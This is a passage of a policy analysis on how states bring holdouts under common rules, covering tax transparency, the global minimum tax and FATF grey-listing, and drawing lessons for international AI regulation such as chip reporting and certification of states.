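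The treaties were also weak. A government had to ask about a specific taxpayer and already have well-documented grounds for suspicion, so it could not ask for a list of all its residents with accounts in the haven. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

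France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in August 2009. Over the following months, someone taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing her two undeclared Swiss accounts, which held $160 million. He advised against leaving the money in Switzerland or bringing it home, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had such an agreement with France. She brought the money back to France only after newspapers reported on the tapes.

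### Where the deposits went

To find out whether other depositors did what the wealth manager suggested, Johannesen and Zucman used confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world. For every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, the data showed how much the residents of each country had on deposit in each of 13 havens, such as how much French residents held in Switzerland. Those 13 havens held about three-quarters of the deposits in all the havens that report to the bank.

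They then estimated the equation

log(Dᵢⱼₜ) = α + βSᵢⱼₜ + γᵢⱼ + θₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

where D is the deposits that residents of country i hold in haven j in quarter t, and S is 1 if the two have a treaty and 0 if they don't. The term γ allows for anything permanent about a pair of countries, such as distance or a shared language. The term θ allows for anything that affected all pairs in the same quarter, such as the financial crisis. What remains, β, is the change in deposits after a treaty compared with pairs that had none. Their estimate for β was −0.1156, which means that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%.

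Most of the fall in deposits came at least two quarters after signature, which fits the three to five quarters that treaties usually took to enter into force. Some deposits belong to companies that had no reason to react. If tax evaders own about half the money, as Johannesen and Zucman think likely, a treaty reduced evaders' deposits by about 22%.

Little of the money in havens went home. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but the havens that signed the most treaties tended to lose deposits to those that signed few. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits fell by 15%, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits grew by 60%. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose by an average of 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with that country, but did not rise in havens that had one.

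A rough calculation suggests that little of the money left havens altogether. If French residents have $100 billion in havens, $10 billion of it in Switzerland, a treaty with Switzerland that reduces their Swiss deposits by 11% moves $1.1 billion. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that a treaty with a haven of that size raises deposits in the other havens by an average of 1.2%, which on $90 billion is also about $1.1 billion.

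Two checks support the claim that treaties caused the fall. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not change in response to treaties, and countries had not chosen to sign treaties with havens where their residents' deposits were already shrinking. The evidence that money moved to other havens is less robust. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for everything that might have changed in each country and each haven from year to year, they still found a modest fall after a treaty but could no longer detect a shift to other havens.

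Deposits could also have stayed where they were while their owners began to pay tax. Swiss records offer a test of this, because European account holders could avoid a withholding tax on interest by declaring the interest at home. Only 10–20% of the interest was declared, and the share grew no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland. But if a French resident owns a Swiss account through a shell company in Panama, the statistics count the money as Panamanian. Almost a quarter of all haven deposits nominally belonged to other havens, and Johannesen and Zucman found signs that the owners of these accounts reacted much more strongly to the treaties than other owners did.

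### From requests to automatic reports

Johannesen and Zucman suggested asking havens to sign treaties with every country and making the treaties more demanding. Governments did both in 2014, when they agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, which they phased in from 2016. Banks and other financial institutions must identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling assets. Every year, the bank's government sends these reports to the government of the country where the customer lives, even if nobody suspects the customer of anything. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, including those of the main offshore centres.

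Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared foreigners' deposits in havens with those in other countries, which had less secrecy to lose, from late 2014 to September 2017. They estimated that the standard's early effect was to reduce deposits in havens by 11.5%. That figure is a fall across havens as a group, whereas the 11% effect of a treaty is what one haven lost, mostly to other havens.

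Casi and colleagues also found that the United States, which has not joined the standard, emerged as an attractive place for foreigners' deposits once banks elsewhere began collecting the information. In their 2018 working paper, they had called it only a potentially attractive destination. Deposit statistics show where money is but not whether its owner declares it, so we cannot use them to determine how much of the money that reached American banks was hidden from tax authorities.

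The United States already gets information about its own taxpayers through the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which since 2014 has required foreign financial institutions to report Americans' accounts to the US tax authority. Joining the common standard would therefore help other governments more than it would help the American one.

### What the Danish tax authority could see

A better measure than deposits is how much offshore wealth remains hidden from tax authorities. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimated this with the Danish tax administration, and *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) summarises their findings and others'. Automatic exchange may have closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, cutting the wealth that escaped the tax authority to about a third. Total offshore wealth did not fall. Many owners left their money where it was,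 but the Danish authority could now see it.

Denmark may have done better than most. Its tax administration can use the reports it receives, while many poorer countries get none because a government must be able to collect and send such data before it can receive any. Some participants also choose not to share information with developing countries. Parrinello reports that, worldwide, the wealth havens disclose under the standard is about 40% less than researchers think is held there.

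Part of the difference comes from shell companies. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. Tax authorities that shared figures could match 82–96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer. For entities that merely hold investments, Denmark and Britain could identify the owners of only 60%. A company that does real business does not have to name its owners, and the account holder initially declares whether it does.

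In some cases, people hiding money effectively report on themselves. Leaked records from a large bank in the Isle of Man showed that, for 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries, the bank had passed the duty to report to investment funds, trust companies and other small firms. The clients themselves controlled some of these.

Other people moved their wealth into assets that the standard did not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British property. This is still regulatory arbitrage, although the owner changes the kind of asset as well as its location. Governments plan to close the gap by exchanging information about property and crypto-assets from 2028, but as of January 2026 only 50 countries had committed to do so for property and 75 for crypto-assets.

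Participation also has little effect if a haven does not enforce the rules. Parrinello cites research by Alstadsæter and colleagues in which strong enforcement raised the amount of money returning home by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response.

These results still suggest that the Common Reporting Standard worked better than the treaties of 2009. It is harder to say why, because governments widened the coverage and made the reports automatic at the same time. A full network of the old treaties might have stopped people from moving money between havens but still caught few of them, because governments seldom requested information.

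Spengel, Casi and colleagues (2019), in *A Call to Action*, argue that a global system can end cross-border evasion only if no attractive location remains, and they want international pressure on the United States to join. They may be right about ending evasion, but Denmark closed most of its gap while the United States, the world's largest financial centre, stayed out. Partial participation still helps because each hidden account that becomes visible brings in some tax, whatever happens to the others. Control of published model weights depends more on the least restrictive state, because weights published there can be copied everywhere else.

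### A tax that other states can collect

The global minimum tax deals with the low rates that havens offer companies, and its designers did not rely on every haven agreeing to it. In October 2021 the OECD's negotiating group on tax avoidance, which now has 147 member jurisdictions, agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. According to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), no member has to adopt the rules, but every member accepts that others may apply them.

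Suppose a multinational books $100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The haven collects $5 million, which is $10 million less than the 15% minimum requires. Under the rules, the haven has the first chance to collect the rest through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect the $10 million. If that country hasn't adopted the rules either, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect the money and divide it by a formula.

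| | Haven collects | Other states collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax; haven charges 5% | $5 million | Nothing | $5 million |
| Minimum tax; haven charges 5% | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Minimum tax; haven tops up to 15% | $15 million | Nothing | $15 million |

Once enough other countries apply the rules, the company pays $15 million whatever the haven does, so the haven's low rate no longer attracts it. If the haven keeps that rate, foreign treasuries collect $10 million that it could collect itself by raising the tax, so it does better to raise it. In the model of Caparrós and Finus, somebody had to compensate a reluctant state for joining. Here the haven may still lose business its low rate attracted, but refusing to join no longer protects that business.

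In practice, the rules exempt part of the profit from real staff and buildings in a country, and they now treat some tax incentives more generously. They don't cover smaller companies. The backstop also works only if the group does business in a country that applies it, but a large multinational can hardly avoid every such country.

### The exemption for American companies

The United States had been one of the strongest backers of the minimum tax, but President Trump withdrew American support on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration objected most to the backstop, because other countries could use it to tax an American multinational's profits in the United States. In May, Congress considered section 899, a retaliatory tax on certain payments to people and companies from countries whose taxes it saw as unfair. In June, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed in principle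 to exempt American multinationals, and the administration then asked Congress to drop section 899, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*.

All 147 members of the OECD's negotiating group accepted a version of that deal on 5 January 2026. Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, a multinational headquartered in a qualifying country can choose to be exempt from both the top-up tax that a parent company's country collects and the backstop. It still has to pay the domestic top-up tax of any country that has one. In January 2026 the United States was the only qualifying country.

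To qualify, a country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% on a substantial share of large companies' domestic income, and a broad tax on their foreign profits. U.S. officials argued that American companies already faced a minimum tax at home and levies of 12.6% to 14% on foreign profits, according to Accounting Today's *OECD finalizes agreement on global minimum tax*.

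The test for foreign profits is also looser than the ordinary country-by-country rule, because it averages the tax rate across countries. If a group earns $100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5% and another $100 million in a country that taxes them at 25%, it pays $30 million on $200 million, an average of 15%. Under the ordinary rule it would owe another $10 million on its haven profits, but its average rate already meets the 15% minimum.

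Small states had less choice. The Government of Liechtenstein told its parliament that the country had to write the new exemptions into its own law to keep the OECD's recognition of its minimum tax. The backstop was designed to make refusal pointless for a country like Liechtenstein, but it could not do so for a country able to threaten foreign companies with a tax of its own.

The minimum tax did survive. *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* (Sarson, 2026) argues that the arrangement leaves little room for countries without an American-style minimum tax to demand the same treatment. *US' Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty*, a 2026 commentary in Bloomberg Government, argues that even Congress can choose only from a narrow range of tax policies if it wants to keep the exemption.

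The exemption could still give foreign groups a new reason to move their headquarters to the United States, a possibility raised in Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*. The OECD's members have promised to review the evidence by 2029, including whether companies have restructured in this way or moved more profit to havens without a domestic top-up tax. They have also promised to act on any serious problem, but have not agreed what they would do if the United States refused to cooperate.

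### Could an AI rule have a backstop?

The minimum tax works because one government can collect the tax that another does not, and ten million dollars is worth the same whether Bermuda or Germany collects it. An AI rule could work similarly where a strict state can act before anyone is hurt to add the safeguard that a permissive state left out.

Suppose a lax state lets a developer skip $10 million of safety testing. If every strict country where the developer wants to sell access requires the tests anyway, the developer saves nothing by moving there. The lax state might as well require the tests itself and keep the testing jobs. The European Union's AI Act already works partly this way, because it also covers foreign providers.

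The comparison with tax havens fails for openly published AI models, because a government can collect unpaid tax years later with interest but cannot recall published weights. Strict states could fine the publisher's other businesses, but only if it has some in their jurisdiction.

Automatic reporting could help earlier, while a developer is still training its model. Data centre operators could tell a customer's home government whenever the customer rents a large number of chips, much as banks now report foreigners' accounts. The reports would have to be far more frequent than the banks' yearly ones, since SK Telecom's group trained its model in about 73 days. Shell companies could hide the real customer from data centre operators, as they do from banks. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so a reporting system without US participation would miss far more than the Common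 Reporting Standard does.

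## Does grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force change what states do?

A government can decline to join the Common Reporting Standard, as the United States has, but it can hardly avoid the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Although FATF has only about forty members and no treaty gives it power over other states, it and its regional partners assess almost every jurisdiction in the world. FATF then publishes the names of those that fall furthest short.

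The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments created FATF, according to Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026). Its standards are recommendations that states do not ratify. They ask governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments, and track who really owns companies. Regional bodies, such as GIABA in West Africa and MONEYVAL in Europe, hold countries outside FATF to the same standards. Representatives of more than 200 jurisdictions attended FATF's meeting in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That is more than twice as many as have joined the Budapest Convention.

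If a published list can get states to change their laws, supporters of universal AI rules may not need to wait for every government to sign a treaty. But they would need to know whether the new laws prevent any of the conduct they ban.

### From an evaluation to a list

The process starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts, mostly from other governments, examine a country's laws and how well they work. The current round began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. Each country receives a list of the most important improvements and has three years to make them.

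FATF puts some of the countries with poor results under closer review. If serious weaknesses remain after an observation period, it draws up an action plan. A government that commits to the plan goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. One that does not cooperate can go on the black list. FATF updates both lists every February, June and October. Once a grey-listed country has largely completed its plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms are in use and likely to last. FATF then decides whether to take the country off the list.

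FATF asks other countries to do very little about a grey-listed one. It encourages them to consider its findings when they assess risks, but does not call for extra checks on the country's customers (FATF, 2026). It asks them to do more about countries on its black list. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, FATF currently wants extra checks on business with Myanmar and "countermeasures" against Iran and North Korea. For North Korea, these include closing its banks' foreign branches and ending their accounts with foreign banks.

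The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). FATF removed four in October and added none, leaving 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

FATF takes a long time to grey-list a country. It added four countries in 2026: Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February, and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June. Each was listed 17 to 20 months after the adoption of the evaluation that found the problems.

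### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the list

FATF grey-listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024 because of weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit payments. The government agreed to an action plan. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), it strengthened bank supervision, made information on company ownership easier to get, and opened more investigations and prosecutions for money laundering and terrorist financing. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete. After an inspection, it took the country off the list on 30 October.

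Three other countries left the list on the same day. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, gave examples of what each had improved.

| Country | Listed | Time on the list | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | 4 years | Finding and investigating terrorist financing |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | 3 years | Company transparency and laundering investigations |
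| Monaco | June 2024 | 2 years 4 months | Seizing property suspected to come from crime |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | 2 years | Cooperation with other countries |

Other governments have made less progress. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and both have missed every deadline in their plans. FATF acknowledges that Haiti faces a social, economic and security crisis, so its delay may be due more to limited capacity than to unwillingness. Vietnam has also fallen behind. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that FATF will consider further steps if it sees no tangible improvement by February 2027.

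The four removals show that governments change their laws and practices while they are on the list, but not how much they would have changed without being listed. A government that has just had a bad evaluation already knows what is wrong and may want to fix it anyway.

Removal from a list is also weaker evidence of reform than it seems. In 2000, before the grey list existed, FATF began a more aggressive list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) recounts that FATF listed 16 jurisdictions within four months and eight more the next year. By 2006 it had removed all 24, although the paper describes the results as a mixture of compliance, partial compliance and continued non-compliance. FATF then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly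 criticised it.

### Why a warning can cost money

A bank in Abidjan that wants to pay a supplier in New York usually needs an account at a bank that operates there, an arrangement called correspondent banking. If the foreign bank decides that clients in Côte d'Ivoire have become too risky or too expensive to check, it can charge more, ask more questions or close the account. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this kind of pressure "market enforcement" because private firms apply it, while FATF only publishes the information.

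The law sometimes adds to the pressure. Finance in Africa reports that European Union law designates grey-listed countries as high-risk, which requires European institutions to apply extra checks to transactions involving them. American banks do not have to make extra checks on every customer connected with a grey-listed country.

It is hard to measure how much grey-listing costs a country. Finance in Africa blames it for a fall of about 75% in foreign direct investment in Nigeria, to $29.8 million in the second quarter of 2024. But investment in a single country can fall for many reasons, as IBON's *PH exits FATF grey list* notes about the Philippines, which was also once grey-listed. Comparisons of many countries are more informative, but their results disagree.

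Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, produced the best-known estimate. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list, and estimated

yᵢₜ = αdᵢₜ + βxᵢₜ + μᵢ + εᵢₜ

where y is the foreign capital flowing into country i in quarter t, as a percentage of that quarter's GDP, and d is 1 around the time of a listing and 0 otherwise. The term μ allows for permanent differences between countries, and x stands for everything else that might matter, such as American interest rates or the country's credit rating. The effect of listing is α.

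Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate control variables, far too many to include. They chose among them with the lasso, a machine-learning method that penalises a model for every variable it uses, so that only the most useful remain. They ran it once to find variables that predict capital inflows and again to find variables that predict grey-listing, then put both sets into an ordinary regression. The second run matters because something that makes a listing more likely, such as a weak economy, could also drive investors away.

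The estimate for α was −7.6, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.5 to −4.6. This is a percentage of quarterly GDP, though people often quote it as a loss of 7.6% of GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion a quarter, so it would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in each affected quarter.

The figure depends partly on which quarters count as affected. The main estimate covers the quarter of the announcement and the three quarters on either side. The fall is 4.8% with one quarter on each side and 8.2% with four. A wider window can capture early reactions from investors who expected the listing, but also the effects of unrelated bad news. Listings were also rare, at about 0.7% of the observations.

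In a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that listing has a smaller effect, reducing inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same imaginary country. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points at the moment of publication, when little else about the country would have changed. Their figure may be lower than the IMF paper's partly because they set out to measure what the formal listing adds to the adjustments banks have already made during the evaluation.

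Case-Ruchala and Nance re-examined Morse's estimate that listing cut inflows to banks by about 15–16% and found no effect. Her main analysis excluded observations with missing data, which left only 10 of the 47 listed countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. They had to drop Morse's control variables to do this, but dropping them from the ten-country sample had made little difference, so the choice of countries seems to explain the change. They also found no effect on foreign holdings of shares and bonds.

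These results are easier to reconcile if some countries lose much more than others. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those more open to trade and foreign capital. A poor country with few foreign investors has less to lose, so a sample with many such countries could show no average effect. Banks can also buy detailed information about individual clients, which makes a list of whole countries less useful to them.

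The list might also change a government's behaviour even if the expected losses never occur. Finance ministers cannot tell in advance which estimate will apply to their country, and fear of the highest one may be enough to make them act. Case-Ruchala and Nance, who doubt that investors react, still report that most FATF insiders consider the lists necessary. Some researchers they cite put more weight on embarrassment and pressure from other governments.

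In *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, Nershi (2024) compared countries on the old list of non-cooperative jurisdictions with weighted combinations of other countries that had resembled them before they were listed. Being on the list contributed to a significant fall in GDP per person in some of the listed countries, but news of a major laundering case had no significant effect on a country's economy. Financial institutions also did not suffer losses after news that they were involved in a laundering investigation. If these findings hold generally, governments have a stronger financial reason to get off the list than to stop the laundering.

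### More prosecutions, but how much less laundering?

FATF tries to close that gap by judging countries on both technical compliance (having the laws and institutions that the recommendations describe) and effectiveness (getting results with them). Since its listing in February 2025, Nepal has fixed the remaining technical flaws in its system for freezing the assets of terrorists and weapons traffickers. The six items still on its action plan all concern effectiveness, such as supervising banks and casinos better, punishing illegal money-transfer businesses and investigating more laundering.

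Thomson said in October 2026 that assessors had rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the outcomes they examined in the world's least developed countries. IFC Review's *A united front* says that over a third of those countries have been on the grey list at some time. These figures suggest that many poor countries still have systems that work badly after years of evaluations and warnings. They do not prove that listing failed, because they do not compare the same countries before and after listing.

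Even the evidence of effectiveness is indirect. A country can satisfy part of its plan by showing that it investigates and prosecutes more people, but prosecutions can rise without laundering falling. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results do not show that listing reduces money laundering. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

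The share of criminal money that authorities take is a more relevant measure. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) collect estimates that range from 0.1% to 1.1% of illicit funds. At those rates, a criminal organisation with $1 million in profits would lose $1,000 to $11,000. Fracassi and colleagues also cite an estimate that firms spend $200 billion to $400 billion a year complying with the rules.

Seizures understate the benefits if the rules deter some criminals or force others to pay more to hide their money. The percentages are also rough, because nobody knows the total amount of illicit funds. But even if the true share seized were ten times the highest estimate, almost 90% of the money would still escape. The FATF acknowledges that recovery of criminal assets is low around the world and has issued guidance to improve it (FATF, 2025). According to FATF (2026), its new evaluations put more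 weight on results than the old ones did.

The black list has not stopped the worst cases. Extensive fraud still comes from Myanmar, much of it from compounds where criminals force captives to run online scams. FATF has threatened Myanmar with countermeasures if the country makes no further progress by February 2027. Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016. North Korea has faced countermeasures for many years, yet FATF reports that its connections with the international financial system have increased. Some of these governments may be unable to comply, but others have decided to accept the penalties, as the owners of shadow-fleet tankers have.

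A further problem is that a bank can have every procedure FATF recommends and still learn of a fraud after the money has gone. Thomson cited evidence from Thailand that stolen money can leave the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims take an average of 20 hours to notice the fraud.

### Why poor countries object

According to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), more than half of the countries on the grey list in February 2025 were in Sub-Saharan Africa. In *Greylisted and Red Flags*, Insight Threat Intelligence counted only three members of the "Global North" on FATF's lists that year: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Critics say that FATF punishes countries for being poor. They argue that poor countries have fewer trained investigators and that their small banking systems handle little of the world's dirty money. If foreign banks leave, families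 may find it harder to receive money from relatives abroad, and firms may struggle to pay for imports. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by De Koker and colleagues that associates grey-listing with less foreign aid and less lending from international institutions.

FATF (2024) responded to these complaints by changing its criteria. A country with poor results now has priority for review if it meets at least one of three conditions:

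- it belongs to FATF;
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, unless it has two banks or fewer;
- its financial sector has assets of more than $10 billion.

FATF will not give priority to a least developed country unless its members agree that the country poses a significant risk, and even then it may allow two years of observation before deciding. FATF expects these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

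The list has already changed. Only four of the 18 jurisdictions now on it (Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan) are in Sub-Saharan Africa, and the four that FATF added in 2026 include Kuwait, a rich country. The new criteria explain at most part of this change, because several African countries left by finishing their plans. In October 2026 FATF also agreed to introduce evaluations designed for low-capacity countries (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026). It has begun inviting a few non-members to its meetings as guests, including Barbados, Namibia and Thailand that month. Guests can join discussions, but members still make the decisions.

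FATF's reply about lost banking services is less convincing. It says that its standards do not call for cutting off entire classes of customers, and it asks governments to protect humanitarian aid and money that migrants send home. But it cannot order a private bank to keep an unprofitable client, and fear of losing banking services is part of why governments comply. If every bank followed FATF's advice and judged each client separately, grey-listing would probably do less harm to the country's economy and put less pressure on its government.

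Lagarda and Verastegui find that when a country completes its action plan and is removed from the list, it regains only 40–70% of the lost inflows, probably because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended. A country that lost $500 million a quarter would get back $200 million to $350 million. Partial recovery weakens the incentive for listed countries to reform, although it gives other countries more reason to avoid being listed.

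How FATF treats its most powerful members will also affect how fair the system looks. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December. Russia, whose membership FATF has suspended, is on neither its grey list nor its black list.

### What would make an AI list hurt?

Some proposals for an international AI body include a list of states with weak AI rules. Such a list could start without a treaty and cover countries that never agreed to it, but it would do little more than embarrass the listed governments unless private firms had reason to fear dealing with their countries. The makers of AI chips and the companies that rent out those chips are the nearest equivalent to correspondent banks. They might refuse customers in a listed country if their own governments could punish them for helping a dangerous developer.

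For now, the pressure would also fall on the wrong states. Almost all frontier developers are in the United States and China, which are both FATF members and which few foreign firms could afford to leave. A list would have more influence over countries such as Malaysia that rent out data centres, and over smaller states that may later be able to host dangerous training.

FATF's timetable would be far too slow for AI rules. In 2026 it listed four countries about a year and a half after their evaluations, and the four it removed had spent two to four years on the list. At that pace, a country might fix its AI rules three and a half to five and a half years after assessors found the problem. At the rates assumed earlier, the cost of training a given dangerous model would fall to a tenth in one to two years.

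Partial enforcement also helps less against open publication than against laundering. Suppose a country's controls stop 90% of what they should. If launderers try to move $10 million in ten equal payments, the controls stop about $9 million. If developers try to publish ten equally dangerous models, and the regulator has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one becomes available to everyone.

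## What could bring AI holdouts under common rules?

A grey list for AI would matter more if other countries' trade laws referred to it, so that a country with a bad rating lost chips and customers. A treaty cannot bind a holdout directly, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A rule that most states follow for long enough can become customary law, which binds nearly all states, but that usually takes many years.

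Other governments have two ways to bring a holdout under common rules. They can change their own laws so that staying out puts the holdout at a disadvantage, or they can rely on a duty the holdout has already accepted, such as every UN member's duty to carry out Security Council decisions.

### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest changing trade laws. The International AI Organization (IAIO) they propose would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the states that met them. Each state would license and inspect its own companies. The design borrows from FATF, the IMO's audits of flag states and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel.

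To earn a certificate, a state would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it would license three things:

- **Frontier models**, for example those trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The developer would describe the training run to the regulator in advance and have the model evaluated for risks. The regulator would then control access to the model, including exports and copying of the weights.
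- **Companies** that train with large amounts of compute. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules before.
- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse unlicensed customers and report frontier training.

SK Telecom's model would have needed a licence on these figures, since it took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations on more than 1,000 chips. But the thresholds would have to keep falling. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years, partly because fewer operations are needed. A fixed threshold would therefore let through more dangerous models every year.

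If a state failed the audit, certified states would refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to it, and would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. The scheme would not need the holdout's consent, because nobody would be ordering it to do anything. American aviation rules already work similarly. The Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards, and can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short.

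Aircraft are easier to control than AI products because they have to land, whereas a customs officer cannot see which model helped to write a program or design a machine part. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They mention techniques for marking digital files and proving that nobody has tampered with them. These would help an honest seller prove where a product came from, but would do little to expose a dishonest one.

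### Why a member would enforce the bans

Enforcing a trade ban costs money. Suppose a state sells $10 billion of AI products a year to certified states and does $1 billion of business with a holdout. If enforcement is voluntary, the state loses $1 billion by joining the ban, while other states get most of the added safety. Each state would therefore rather leave enforcement to others.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with the holdout would then lose its own certificate, and with it up to $10 billion of sales. They say this reverses the usual collective-action problem. States normally have to find the will to punish a violator, but under this rule punishment would be the default, and states would have to agree to change the rules to avoid it.

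The threat works only if the group is large enough. If the certified states bought just $500 million from the same exporter, the exporter would do better to give up its certificate and keep the $1 billion of business with the holdout. Starting with a small group, as Trager and colleagues suggest, is therefore risky. They argue that a few states might agree sooner, and that a broad agreement becomes easier once those few can credibly go ahead without the rest. Both points are reasonable, but the first members would have to include some very large buyers or suppliers. Ho and colleagues add that a club of like-minded states may find it harder to enlist others later.

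The scheme could also unravel. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, it might set off a cascade that made enforcement voluntary or ended the agreement. A large member might also weaken the scheme without leaving. Other governments exempted American companies from parts of the global minimum tax after the United States threatened to retaliate, and the IAIO's members would have a similar reason to keep certifying a large market that had stopped enforcing the bans.

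### Would the bans be legal?

Most of the states involved belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit how far members can discriminate between trading partners. It is debatable whether these agreements cover AI, but Trager and colleagues assume they do and argue that the bans could comply. The agreements make exceptions for measures needed to protect life or health, and for action a state considers necessary for its essential security. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

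Trager and colleagues expect that a WTO panel might still apply a necessity test to a ban. The panel would consider how important the ban's aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. The researchers think AI's risks are easily serious enough to make the aim important, but that how much a ban contributes and whether there are milder alternatives depend on how governments design it.

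Refusing chips to an unlicensed data centre would contribute directly to safety, while refusing furniture from a factory that plans its deliveries with an uncertified model would help only by putting pressure on the factory's government, which is harder to defend as necessary. Trade exceptions usually concern the finished product, and Trager and colleagues claim only that they arguably extend to production methods. Governments could therefore more easily justify restricting trade in chips and AI services than in everything that AI had helped to produce.

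Trager and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance do better. That is encouraging, although governments may accept such enforcement mainly where they already agree on the aim.

### Help, models and computing power

A state might also join because it gains something. Ho and colleagues list possible inducements such as money and technical help to implement the standards, and access to advanced AI and computing resources. They also mention import restrictions on AI from uncertified countries. The IAIO could also inspect companies for a government that lacked the staff, and that government would only have to handle the penalties.

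The offer of inspectors suits states that are unable to enforce rules, not those that are unwilling to. It would cost little compared with building a regulator in every country. Trager and colleagues would have national regulators, rather than the IAIO, inspect the leading developers, because IAIO inspectors might learn technical secrets and pass them to rival states. Other states would therefore have to trust American officials to inspect American companies and Chinese officials to inspect Chinese ones.

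Access to AI models is a weaker incentive than it was in 2023. Ho and colleagues describe an international partnership that would supply safe, advanced models to member states. A government that can download Kimi K3 for free has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for a model, unless the partnership's model is much better. But a better model could also do more harm if it leaked, a danger that Ho and colleagues recognise. Computing power is easier to offer safely, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

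### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined trade restrictions with help for poorer countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 4 forbids parties to trade in these chemicals with non-parties and restricts imports of products that contain them, such as refrigerators. It exempts non-parties that can show they follow the rules anyway. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

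We cannot tell how much of this was due to the trade ban, because developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid much of their cost of switching to other chemicals. Large chemical companies also had substitutes to sell.

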